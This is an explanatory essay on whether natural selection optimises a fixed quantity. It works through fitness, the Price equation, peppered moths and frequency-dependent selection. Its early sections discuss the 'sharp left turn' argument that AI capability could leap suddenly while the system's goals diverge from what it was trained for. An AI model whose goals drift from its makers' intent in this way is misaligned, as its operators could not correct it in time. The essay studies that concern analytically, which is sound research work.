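# Does natural selection have a utility function, and does human evolution show that AI capability will grow fast?

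## What is being asked, and what fitness and utility mean

The argument from human evolution uses the history of our species to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop. Natural selection shaped animals for hundreds of millions of years without producing one that could smelt iron. Then a single species of ape went from stone tools to Moon landings with little genetic change. Some people who study AI take this as a precedent and expect AI systems to make a similarly sudden and broad leap in capability. Many of them also conclude from this history that a process can optimise a creature for one thing and produce one that wants other things.

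The best-known statements of the argument come from two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), described the leap as a "sharp left turn", a sudden, broad gain in capability during which an AI's good behaviour fails to carry over. Both writers treat evolution as having optimised our ancestors for fitness. This can mean at least three different things, and telling them apart takes some definitions.

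### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because some heritable traits lead to more surviving offspring than others. Suppose a colony has 1,000 aphids, insects that can reproduce by cloning, and 100 of them have an inherited waxy coat that keeps off parasites. A plain aphid leaves one surviving offspring on average, and a waxy one leaves 1.2. A generation later there are 900 plain aphids and 120 waxy ones, so the waxy share has risen from 10% to just under 12%. After twenty generations it is about 81%, although no aphid aimed to increase it.

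Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring of an organism or a type (or, for a gene, the expected number of copies). Here it is 1.2 for waxy aphids and 1 for plain ones. Mean fitness, the average over every member of the population, starts at 1.02 and rises towards 1.2 as the waxy type spreads. Relative fitness compares a type's fitness with that average, usually by dividing the first by the second. For the waxy aphids it starts near 1.18 and falls towards 1 because more of their competitors are also waxy, although each waxy aphid leaves as many offspring as before. Averaged over the whole population, relative fitness is always 1, so selection cannot raise it. This matters because Yudkowsky names "relative inclusive reproductive fitness" as the thing selection optimised.

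Defining fitness as the expected number of offspring avoids an old objection. If fitness were the number of offspring an organism actually left, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry reports wide agreement among philosophers of biology that fitness is instead a tendency, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. A waxy aphid that a ladybird eats on its first day still had a fitness of 1.2, even though it left no offspring.

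Even the expected number is only a first approximation. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. One organism has two offspring every year. Another has one in odd years and three in even years, so it also averages two. If all their descendants keep to the same pattern, after ten generations the steady organism has 1,024 descendants and the variable one has 243. (The entry prints 512 for the steady one, which is a doubling short.) Growth multiplies, so a lean year shrinks every later generation. Brandon therefore subtracts a correction from the average:

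A*(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ)Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)

A* is the fitness of organism O in environment E, the Qᵢ are the numbers of offspring it might have, P(Qᵢ) is the probability of each, and σ² is the variance in those numbers. Brandon calls f a dummy function because its form depends on the details of each case of selection. Pence and Ramsey look for a single formula instead. Their proposal, which the encyclopedia also describes, defines fitness by the long-run growth rate of a lineage, which is 2 for the steady organism and about 1.73 for the variable one. The expected number of offspring is good enough for most purposes, but anyone who holds that selection optimises one exact quantity needs to say which quantity it is.

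### Inclusive fitness

Animals often help their relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in the 1960s to account for this. An organism's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. The weight is one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin.

*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) works through the case of siblings. A gene leads an animal to give up c offspring of its own, and as a result its full siblings raise b more between them. Selection favours the gene when ½b > c. If the helper gives up one offspring and its siblings gain three, ½b is 1.5, which is more than 1, so helping spreads. If the siblings gain only 1.5, ½b is 0.75, which is less than 1, so helping dies out.

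The "own reproduction" in the definition has to leave out offspring that an animal owes to unusual help from its neighbours. As Wild and West stress, it still includes the ordinary effects of living among others, which every member of the population experiences alike. Leaving out the offspring due to unusual help avoids double counting. The siblings may well carry the helping gene too and help our animal in return, but the extra offspring it raises as a result are already counted in the siblings' inclusive fitness. Counting them again for our animal would turn the condition into b > c, which wrongly predicts that helping will spread when the siblings gain 1.5.

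### Utility functions and gradient descent

A utility function is a fixed rule that gives each outcome a number, such that an agent's choices maximise the expected number. If coffee is worth 5 to someone, tea 3 and no drink 0, they will choose a certain cup of tea over an even chance of coffee or nothing, because the gamble is worth only 2.5. If the chance of coffee rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 3.5 and they will take it. The rule has to be fixed because, if the numbers could change after every choice, some set of numbers would fit any behaviour, and we could predict nothing from calling the person a utility maximiser.

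Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The training program measures the error in the network's outputs, called the loss, works out which small change to each number would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats. Suppose a network has only one adjustable number, w, which it multiplies by its input, and the right output for an input of 2 is 6. At w = 1 the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The error falls as w rises, so the program raises w. With a step size of 0.05, w goes to 1.8, where the error is 5.76, then to 2.28, where it is about 2.07, and continues towards 3.

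Fitness is the biologist's summary of which organisms tend to leave offspring. Nobody wrote it down in advance, as somebody did with the loss in that example. One of the disputes is whether fitness plays the same role in evolution as a loss does in training.

### Three questions inside one phrase

"Evolution optimises for fitness" can be a claim about the process, that selection always raises some fixed quantity. The usual candidate is mean fitness, and the usual picture is a landscape in which a population climbs towards the nearest peak. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, points out that this picture combines two ideas: that a population at rest is at a peak, and that a population in motion is going uphill. Neither follows from the other. Peaks might always be resting places even if selection is bad at getting populations to them, and a population might climb reliably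 but stop before it reaches a peak.

The phrase can also be a claim about behaviour, that organisms act as if they were trying to maximise something. Behavioural ecologists tend to use it this way. They ask which strategy would be rational for an animal if it aimed to maximise its inclusive fitness, then check whether the animal follows that strategy. This doesn't assume that the animal calculates anything. Birch notes that the approach is close to economics, where theorists model people as maximising utility within constraints. Levin and Grafen write in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) that most biologists interested in design have accepted some version of the claim for decades. Critics object that other quantities predict changes in gene frequency accurately in a wider range of mathematical models, which Levin and Grafen do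 not contest.

According to a summary of work by the philosopher Samir Okasha, *Concepts of Agency in Biology (Okasha, 2023)*, biologists who use "as if" language usually apply it to organisms, and sometimes to genes or groups, but not typically to the evolutionary process itself. Asking whether natural selection has a utility function goes further, since it means asking whether the process can be described as an agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes.

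The claim about process can hold while the claim about behaviour fails, even in a textbook case. In regions with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against the disease, while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Birch uses the standard model of this case, which can be illustrated by giving people with one copy a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9, and people with two copies 0. Selection then brings the gene to a frequency of about 9% and holds it there. Mean fitness at that point is about 0.91, and any change in the gene's frequency would lower it. Yet only about one person in six has the protective single copy, the best available trait, because parents with one copy cannot reliably have children with exactly one copy. Birch allows that both claims might still hold if the one about individuals refers to a much longer stretch of time, long enough for a population to escape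 constraints of this kind.

Finally, the phrase can be a claim about what organisms want. Soares gives the example of apes, which eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. An ape cannot think that a meal will increase its inclusive fitness, and for most of history humans could not either, because nobody had the concept. What an organism wants is also separate from how it behaves. A bacterium may act as if it were maximising its fitness even though it wants nothing. Someone who wants a hundred grandchildren could still have none, through bad luck or bad judgement.

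### The argument, premise by premise

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares writes the argument out as a list, but their two essays support this reconstruction:

1. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for one thing, inclusive fitness.
2. It thereby produced a second process, learning in human minds, which runs much faster than selection.
3. Human capability then rose abruptly and across many fields at once.
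4. The causes of that rise were general, so they will also operate when people train AI systems.

For the first premise, Yudkowsky says that selection acted on our ancestors "very strictly around this one thing and nothing else", and he compares fitness to an exact and simple loss function.

The second premise depends on distinguishing an outer process, which shapes learners, from an inner process, which is the learning they then do themselves. In human history, selection is the outer process and learning within a lifetime is the inner one. In the AI version of the argument, the outer process is gradient descent and the inner one is whatever learning or problem-solving the trained network comes to do for itself. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, roughly estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts twenty years,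 each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. Pope accepts the second premise but rejects the fourth, arguing that AI developers do not divide their effort that way.

Yudkowsky describes a human takeoff that lasted 50,000 years, which was already very quick by the standards of selection. Farming began about 40,000 years into it, and most of the technology arrived abruptly at the end. Soares argues from measurements one could make on any animal, such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Humans with machines broke sharply from the earlier trend on all of them. The breadth of the gain matters as much as its pace. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because the abilities that selection built into human brains for life on the savannah also worked for orbital mechanics.

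The fourth premise extends the argument from apes to computers, and both men support it with a claim about what thinking is. Yudkowsky maintains that there is a relatively simple core to why complicated minds work. A creature or program with false beliefs makes predictions that turn out wrong, and the outer process corrects the fault. Almost any outer process will therefore push learners towards the same methods of finding things out. Soares describes an "attractor well" that a learning system slides into once training has pushed it far enough, because it can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different tasks. He adds that the system need not rewrite its own code to get there, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

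Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, restates the shared idea more concretely. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, came to combine generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and continuing to build on those that work. That loop works in any orderly universe, in seventeenth-century physics as in modern biotechnology, so anything that acquires it can keep making discoveries without a teacher. Byrnes thinks evolution is a loose analogy for AI training and prefers others. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist says defenders keep returning to the evolution analogy because human evolution is the only known case of an outer process producing an inner general intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is a sample of one but insists that one case of the real thing should outweigh many cases of something else.

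### One history, two conclusions

The four premises lead to two conclusions. The first, about speed, is that AI will at some point have a fast capability gain, meaning that the range and level of tasks it can do will rise much more steeply than their earlier trend. The second, about goals, is that an AI's aims will not match what its makers trained it for.

The conclusion about goals needs the first premise and the further observation that people do not in fact pursue inclusive fitness. Contraception is the standard evidence for that observation, though it is much disputed. To say that humans departed from what selection optimised, one must be able to say what it optimised. If it was a single quantity, human desires look extremely far from it. The optimist in Davis's dialogue suggests saying instead that selection optimised people to mate, hunt, gather, win allies and avoid disease. People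 do want most of those things, so the gap is smaller on that description. Yudkowsky and Soares also need a difference between beliefs and goals. The world corrects false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that produced the right behaviour in training and would produce the wrong behaviour somewhere else. Soares uses the image of an attractor well that leaves one setting free, namely what the system is trying to achieve.

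The conclusion about speed does not depend on the first premise. The remaining premises still form an argument: a slow process gave rise to a faster one, capability then rose abruptly and broadly, and the causes were general. That argument is no weaker if selection never raised any fixed quantity, or if it favoured different traits in every place and century. Both conclusions are part of what Yudkowsky fears, which is that a fast gain in capability would break, at about the same time, many of the conditions that had kept an AI well behaved, leaving its operators no time to repair them one by one. But a gap between training and goals could also open slowly, and capability could rise suddenly in a system whose goals were fine.

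The objective may still affect how fast capability grows, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued. If human capability jumped because selection began to favour something new, a training process that rewards the same thing throughout might show no such jump.

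## Peppered moths: selection with fixed advantages

It is easiest to judge whether selection ever rewards one thing throughout when a trait keeps the same advantage for many generations. The peppered moth in Britain is close to such a case. It is usually white with black speckles, but one copy of a gene variant is enough to make it almost entirely black. Dark moths became common in the nineteenth century, when factory soot blackened the trees, and have declined quickly since about 1970 as the bark has become cleaner. The textbook explanation is that birds find and eat the moths that aren't camouflaged against the bark.

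### Majerus's experiment

By the 1990s some biologists doubted this. Earlier experimenters had often pinned dead moths to tree trunks, where critics said live ones rarely rest, or had released moths at unnaturally high densities. The geneticist Michael Majerus designed a larger experiment to meet these objections but died in 2009 before publishing the results. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed them in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012).

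Over six years Majerus released 4,864 moths in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge. Each night he put twelve moths on randomly chosen branches, each in its own netting sleeve. He removed the sleeves before dawn, noted where the moths had settled, and checked again four hours after sunrise. He counted missing moths as eaten, since these moths rarely fly by day, and with binoculars he saw birds take about a quarter of them. While climbing the trees he found 135 wild moths at rest, 35% of them on trunks, so the older experiments had been less unnatural than the critics thought.

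Of the 4,522 pale moths, 963 (21%) disappeared, compared with 100 of the 342 dark ones (29%). After allowing for year-to-year variation in overall losses, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 91% of a pale moth's (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Wild moths live for several days, so this daily difference is enough to explain the local decline in dark moths, which implies a disadvantage of 10% to 20% per generation.

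With so few dark moths, any single year's results are weak evidence. In 2006 the dark moths did slightly better, losing 6 of 34 while the pale moths lost 145 of 774. But the relative disadvantage of being dark did not vary significantly between years, although the dark share of the local moths fell from 10% to 1% during the experiment. These data therefore show no sign that a pale moth's advantage depended on how many others were pale. This makes the peppered moth a case where selection should raise a fixed quantity, if it does so anywhere.

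### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The mathematics starts with bookkeeping. Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of it, has fitness wᵢ, and has a value zᵢ for some trait, such as the darkness of its wings. Mean fitness is w̄. After one generation, the share of the population that descends from type i is

qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄

Offspring may differ from their parents, so let zᵢ′ be the average trait value among type i's offspring. The population's mean trait then goes from Σqᵢzᵢ to Σqᵢ′zᵢ′. Subtracting the first from the second, and splitting the difference in two, gives

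Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum is the change that occurs because some types leave more descendants than others. Putting in the formula for qᵢ′ turns it into the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by mean fitness. (Covariance is positive when high values of one go with high values of the other.) So

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

This is the Price equation, named after George Price. Its second term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, including mutation.

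The trait can be fitness itself. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, takes this route to a theorem that the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. If offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, the second term is zero, and

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

Variance is never negative, so mean fitness rises every generation until all members of the population are equally fit. In the aphid colony described earlier, the variance in fitness starts at 0.0036 and the mean at 1.02, so the mean should rise by about 0.0035 in the first generation, and it does.

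Moths reproduce sexually, which complicates the analysis because a parent passes on only half its genes to each offspring. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala worked through a simplified example in which a breeder selects moths for light color. One gene has a light variant and a dark one, and the breeder tends to reject moths that look too dark.

| Gene copies | Moths | Chance of breeding | Breeders |
|---|---|---|---|
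| Two light | 36 | 1 | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 0.75 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 0.5 | 8 |

If a moth's fitness is its chance of breeding, the mean fitness of the original hundred is 80/100, or 0.80. The light variant starts at 60% of all copies. The 80 moths that breed have 160 copies, of which 108 are light, so the light variant's frequency rises to 67.5%. If they mate at random, about 45.6% of the next generation will have two light copies, 43.9% one of each and 10.6% two dark. The mean fitness of that generation is 0.8375, a gain of 0.0375. This gain exactly equals the variance in fitness among the original hundred, 0.03, divided by their mean fitness, 0.80.

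The match is exact because every light copy adds the same 0.25 to a moth's chance of breeding, so the way mating distributes the copies doesn't affect the average. The match fails for the sickle-cell gene, whose copies don't each add the same amount to fitness. At the gene's equilibrium frequency of about 9%, people still differ in fitness, with a variance of about 0.008. Selection among the parents raises mean fitness from 0.909 to 0.918. Then the parents have children, some with two copies of the gene and many with none, and the mean drops back to 0.909. Fisher's own theorem therefore counts only the variance that comes from the separate, additive effects of genes.

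Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, point out that even this holds in general only when a single gene determines fitness. With two or more genes, mating can break up good combinations faster than selection assembles them. Biologists have built models in which gene frequencies cycle instead of settling, though such models are hard to construct. If differences in fitness are small, or if the genes contribute almost independently, the frequencies settle.

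### What changes when the soot arrives

Now suppose the breeder's preference reverses just after the generation above, when 67.5% of the copies are light. The birds' choices in effect reversed in the same way when soot covered the bark. Moths with two dark copies now always breed, those with one of each still have a 0.75 chance of breeding, and the chance for those with two light copies drops to 0.5.

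Mean fitness falls at once from 0.8375 to 0.6625, although no moth has changed. Selection then starts to raise it again. The variance in fitness is now about 0.027, and dividing that by 0.6625 gives a gain of 0.041, so the next generation has a mean fitness of 0.704. This time mean fitness rises because the light variant is becoming rarer. Its frequency drops from 67.5% to 59.2%, slightly more than it rose in the previous generation.

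Fisher's theorem applies before and after the reversal but doesn't cover the reversal itself, because it gives only the change that selection makes under one set of fitnesses. Fisher knew this and thought that the environment was constantly getting worse for the species living in it. A species can therefore gain fitness by selection in every generation and still be no fitter after a thousand generations. Mean fitness can also fall without any outside change, when an organism's success depends on what its neighbours are like.

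Mutation is the other large omission. Most mutations that affect fitness lower it, so the second term of the Price equation is usually negative, and the population comes to rest where the losses from mutation cancel the gains from selection. That need not be at the highest peak. Harris, whose main interest is in AI systems that design their successors, gives a formula for a population clustered around a peak with a bell-shaped profile:

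λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f is the fitness at the top of the peak, d is the number of traits that mutation can alter, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation's size to the peak's width. The result, λ, is the rate at which the cluster multiplies once it has settled.

In an example with two traits and two fitness peaks, the first peak has a fitness of 10 at the top but is only as wide as a typical mutation, so ν is 1 and λ is 3.8. The second has a fitness of 5 at the top but is ten times as wide, so ν is 0.01 and λ is 4.5. The population on the lower peak outcompetes the other because, although parents at the top of the narrow peak have twice as many offspring, most of those offspring land on its steep sides and have few of their own. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and researchers have observed it in viruses and in self-copying computer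 programs. The simple form of Fisher's theorem also fails in this example, even though the environment doesn't change, because the mean fitness of a population that starts at the top of the narrow peak falls from 10 to 3.8.

One could fairly say that selection still maximises λ in this model, but λ depends on how often and how far genes mutate as well as on how well each organism does.

### Selection as a learning algorithm

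The comparison between evolution and AI training has a formal basis. The simplest link is between evolution and a method called multiplicative weights, which IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) explains through football betting. A gambler gives each tipster on a panel a weight, and after each match multiplies it by a number that reflects how well that tipster did, so tipsters with better records count for more. In the long run the gambler does almost as well as the best tipster on the panel, without knowing at the start who that would be.

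The formula for qᵢ′ works the same way, with types in place of tipsters and relative fitness as the multiplier. If a tipster starts with 10% of the gambler's trust, and their weight grows by a factor of 1.2 per match while the others' weights stay the same, they have 81% of the trust after twenty matches, the same share the waxy aphids reach after twenty generations. *Making the most of potential*, a paper on game theory and genetics, shows that one version of the method is exactly the standard equation of selection.

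With sexual reproduction the link takes a different form. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, describe a repeated game in which the players are genes. A gene's possible moves are its variants, and the frequency of a variant is the probability of playing it. All the players receive the same payoff, which is the fitness of the organism they make up together. Suppose every fitness lies within a tiny distance s of 1. A variant with frequency x then moves to

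x(1 + sm) / (1 + sm̄)

where m measures how well the variant does on average across the genetic partners it meets, and m̄ is the average of m over all the gene's variants. This is the multiplicative weights rule with s as the learning rate. It favours variants that work well in many combinations over those that are brilliant in one.

Two years later, in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), Chastain and colleagues added that the multiplicative weights method maximises a trade-off between cumulative performance and entropy (here, how evenly a gene's variants are spread). This trade-off looks like a fixed objective for evolution, though a different one from mean fitness. Meir and Parkes confirmed that selection matches the method and extended the result to fitness differences of any size. They also dropped the assumption that variants of different genes occur independently, which they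 showed is inconsistent with how the population actually changes. But they rejected the idea that maximising the trade-off shows evolution has found anything good, because any population that settles down will maximise it, wherever it settles.

The Price equation links selection to gradient descent. Its selection term is the covariance between relative fitness and a trait, which equals the trait's variance times the slope of relative fitness against the trait. In the breeding example, let the trait be the number of light copies a moth has. Its variance is 0.48, and each extra copy adds 0.25/0.80, or 0.3125, to relative fitness. The product is 0.15, which matches the rise in the average number of light copies from 1.2 to 1.35. Gradient descent also moves by a slope times a step size, and in a population the trait's existing variance sets the step size.

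Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to many traits at once and writes natural selection and most training methods in one form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the list of traits or network parameters, f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step in each direction, b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. M is the table of variances and covariances among traits in natural selection, and the step size in plain gradient descent.

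Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that this scheme can sort algorithms into parts but can't identify which ones faithfully simulate evolution. Grimmer starts from a population with random mutations and shows that a tight cluster of genotypes climbs the slope of the logarithm of fitness, much as a training program follows the slope of a loss. Several standard training methods qualify as simulations of evolution once the right kind of random noise is added, though Adam, a widely used one, first needs a small change to its momentum term. The proof assumes that organisms reproduce asexually, which moths do not, and that their fitness does not depend on how common their rivals are.

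Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that gradient descent is a kind of selection. A network's parameters vary, settings with a low loss last longer than settings with a high one, and each state resembles the one before. Arthur admits that the gradient steers every change towards a lower loss, while mutations aren't directed towards higher fitness. He thinks this difference barely weakens the argument, since people also call it selection when a breeder controls which animals mate.

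These results make it reasonable to compare one generation of selection with one step of training, but they are much weaker evidence that evolution has an objective in the sense that training does. Frank explicitly says that the Price equation is true by definition, because it takes fitness to be whatever ratio of new share to old share actually occurred. A training program instead starts with a rule for scoring performance and calculates the next state from it. For the moths, birds, bark and soot determined the slope, and its sign changed when the amount of soot changed.

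### Is fitness the target or the measure?

Sotala uses the breeding example to dispute the first premise of the argument from evolution, that selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder favours them. It would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness, because any variant the breeder chose would have had the highest fitness. The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting, so Sotala concludes that natural selection also optimises for particular traits, pale wings at one time and dark wings at another, and that fitness measures how strongly it does so.

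This argument would be hard to resist if biologists could work out fitness only from the later change in shares, but Majerus worked it out by counting missing moths. The disadvantage he found for dark moths was large enough to explain their decline, which light traps had recorded separately. His count could have shown no disadvantage. When he released moths at night to test whether bats were responsible, three species of bat ate dark and pale moths without any significant difference.

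One commenter on Sotala's essay replies that a breeder's preference for lightness comes first and determines which moths are fit, whereas in the woods the surroundings determine which moths survive and reproduce, and the population's colour follows from that. Pale wings became common where bark was clean, and dark wings where it was sooty, because each helped moths survive and reproduce there. Survival and reproduction therefore describe what selection favours better than a list of colours does.

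The reply is right about the explanation, because it also covers traits that nobody has listed yet. Suppose a mutation protects moths against a parasite and has no effect on their wings. We have reason to expect it to spread if we think the woods select for whatever helps moths survive and reproduce, but not if we think they select for colour.

Sotala is right, though, that "whatever helps moths survive and reproduce" does not rank the two colours until we know the state of the bark. Dark moths had the advantage under Victorian soot, and pale moths had it in Majerus's garden. The moths do not inherit this general criterion either. A dark moth inherits a gene for dark wings, with no instruction to match the bark. Another commenter, using fur as the example, suggests that selection was favouring a conditional trait all along, namely long fur in the cold and short fur in the warmth. An animal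 that could switch would cope with a change of climate, but the same commenter concedes that a species that lives in the cold for long enough tends to lose its adaptations to heat.

Training under a constant rule can also favour different behaviour at different times. The first commenter's example is AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training may stop working once opponents learn to counter it, although the reward for winning never changes. Sotala answers that AlphaGo could aim at winning positions directly from the start, whereas evolution gave animals a mixture of motives that affect reproduction more or less indirectly. This difference in what the learner can pursue would remain even if the rule for choosing between learners were equally constant in both cases.

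## Shading trees and toxic bacteria: selection when success depends on others

When plants compete for light, how well a plant does depends on how tall its neighbours are. In Majerus's garden, by contrast, a pale moth's advantage did not seem to depend on how many of its neighbours were pale. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a trait's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are.

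### Trees among bushes

A textbook example starts with a population of bushes that put most of their energy into fruit. A mutant grows a trunk, which uses up energy but lets it shade its neighbours and take their light. Once trunks are common, the trees shade each other and still have to pay for their trunks. Suppose the numbers of surviving offspring are these:

| | Among bushes | Among trees |
|---|---|---|
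| Bush | 3 | 1 |
| Tree | 4 | 2 |

Let x be the share of trees, and let every plant have a random mix of neighbours. A bush then has an average of 3(1 − x) + x = 3 − 2x offspring, and a tree has 4(1 − x) + 2x = 4 − 2x. Trees are always ahead by exactly 1, so they spread from any starting point. But mean fitness is

x(4 − 2x) + (1 − x)(3 − 2x) = 3 − x

which falls from 3 to 2 as trees take over. If trees start at 10% of the population, they make up about 82% after ten generations, and mean fitness has dropped from 2.9 to about 2.18. The population can't go back either, since a mutant bush in the finished forest would leave one offspring while each of its neighbours left two.

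Fisher's theorem still describes part of what happens. In the first generation the share of trees rises by 0.031, which would raise mean fitness by 0.031 if each type kept its initial fitness. But the extra trees also cast more shade, which lowers every plant's fitness by 0.062, so mean fitness falls by 0.031. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, trace the idea to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1932 that selection makes the members of a rare and scattered species better at coping with their surroundings, but that the situation is entirely different once the species is dense and its members compete.

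Selection still raises the share of trees in this example, so we could use that share as a utility function, and it would go up every generation. We would learn little from it, because we chose it after working out which type wins, and a high score doesn't mean that the plants are doing well. But it is a utility function, and it exists only because trees beat bushes at every frequency.

### A cycle with no top

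Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make a toxin called colicin. They carry a small extra piece of DNA with genes for the toxin, a protein that protects them from it, and another protein that bursts a few of the cells to release it. Sensitive strains have no protection. Resistant strains have a mutation in the surface molecule that colicin enters through, but nutrients enter the same way, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. They still grow faster than the toxin-makers, which have to maintain the extra DNA. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* confirmed this order of growth rates in three growth media.

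Each strain can therefore displace one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Toxin-makers kill sensitive cells, resistant cells outgrow toxin-makers, and sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones where there is no toxin.

Imagine a patch of bacteria that goes from all sensitive to all toxin-making, then to all resistant, then back to all sensitive. Suppose there were a function V that gave every possible composition of the patch a number, and that selection raised V at each step. Then

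V(sensitive) < V(toxin-making) < V(resistant) < V(sensitive)

and V(sensitive) would have to be less than itself, which is impossible. The same goes for a cycle that passes through mixtures. If the compositions p₀, p₁, …, pₙ end where they began, a V that rose at every step would give V(p₀) < V(p₁) < … < V(pₙ) = V(p₀). This rules out mean fitness, diversity, the average growth rate and any formula that somebody might invent later.

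The proof needs the population to return to exactly the same composition. If the sensitive cells that come back have also evolved a more efficient metabolism, the cycle isn't closed, and some measure of efficiency might have been rising all along. A V that depended on the date or counted the takeovers so far would also rise at every step, but it would do so whatever process caused the takeovers.

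### The experiment on plates and in flasks

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put the three strains together in an experiment published in 2002. According to Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods*, the experiment addressed why all three occur in nature when only one soon remains in a laboratory flask.

The team grew the mixture for a week, or about 66 bacterial generations, in three settings, with three replicates of each. In the first, they shook the bacteria in flasks of broth and moved a sample to fresh broth every day. In the second, they placed droplets of the separate strains in a honeycomb pattern on plates of agar, a jelly. Each day they pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, so that every strain kept its position. In the third, they did the same but pressed each plate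 down several times at different angles to scramble the pattern.

On the undisturbed plates, all three strains stayed abundant. In the flasks, the sensitive cells and the toxin-makers both fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain. The scrambled plates gave almost the same result as the flasks, so the difference came from mixing rather than from using broth instead of agar.

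In a flask, the toxin reaches sensitive cells everywhere and kills them. The resistant cells then outgrow the toxin-makers. In paired contests in broth, they went through 1.9 times as many doublings in a day as the toxin-makers did. No sensitive cells are left to outgrow the resistant ones. On an undisturbed plate, the strains compete only along the borders between patches. Photographs show resistant patches advancing into toxin-making ones and toxin-making patches advancing into sensitive ones. Sensitive and resistant patches look alike, but sensitive numbers did not steadily fall, so the team inferred that sensitive patches were advancing into resistant ones.

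The cycle here is in the contests between pairs of strains, and it can occur at a particular spot on a plate. No entire population went through it. The flasks ended with one strain, and on the plates all three persisted while replacing one another in patches. After a week, the team found many new resistant mutants among the descendants of the sensitive cells and stopped the experiment, so even at a single spot the cycle may not return exactly to its starting point.

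One step in the cycle is also doubtful for a whole mixed population. As the review *Spatial structure* explains, toxin-makers rarely thrive in a well-mixed environment when they are scarce, because they alone bear the burden of making the toxin while every survivor benefits from the killing. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory dish. In 2004 Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley reported a similar dynamic in the intestines of mice, though The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reported that other researchers were not yet convinced.

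### When evolution does maximise something

Trees and toxic bacteria are both cases of frequency-dependent selection, but only one case has a quantity that always rises. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) worked out what separates the two kinds of case in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*

They write fitness as ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of a type with trait X in environment E. The environment is everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. The established type, called the resident, helps make the environment it lives in. If its population neither explodes nor dies out, its long-run growth rate must be zero. A rare mutant can invade if its growth rate in the resident's environment is above zero. By the time the mutant has taken over, it has changed the environment, and its growth rate is zero too.

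Metz and his co-authors define an optimisation principle as a function ψ of the trait that evolution maximises, whatever the limits on which traits are available. They proved that one exists if and only if there is also a function φ of the environment such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)]

A single number must summarize how well a type copes, and another must summarize how good the environment is. The type must grow when the two numbers add up to more than zero.

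This condition is sufficient for an optimisation principle because every successful invasion raises ψ. The resident's growth rate is zero, so φ(E) = −ψ(X), and a mutant with trait Y therefore grows only if ψ(Y) − ψ(X) is positive. It is harder to show that the condition is also necessary, and that proof is in the paper's appendix.

In the same equation, when ψ goes up, φ at the new equilibrium goes down by the same amount. Evolution makes the environment as bad as the type that copes best can tolerate. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle, or a *Verelendung* principle, after the German word for impoverishment.

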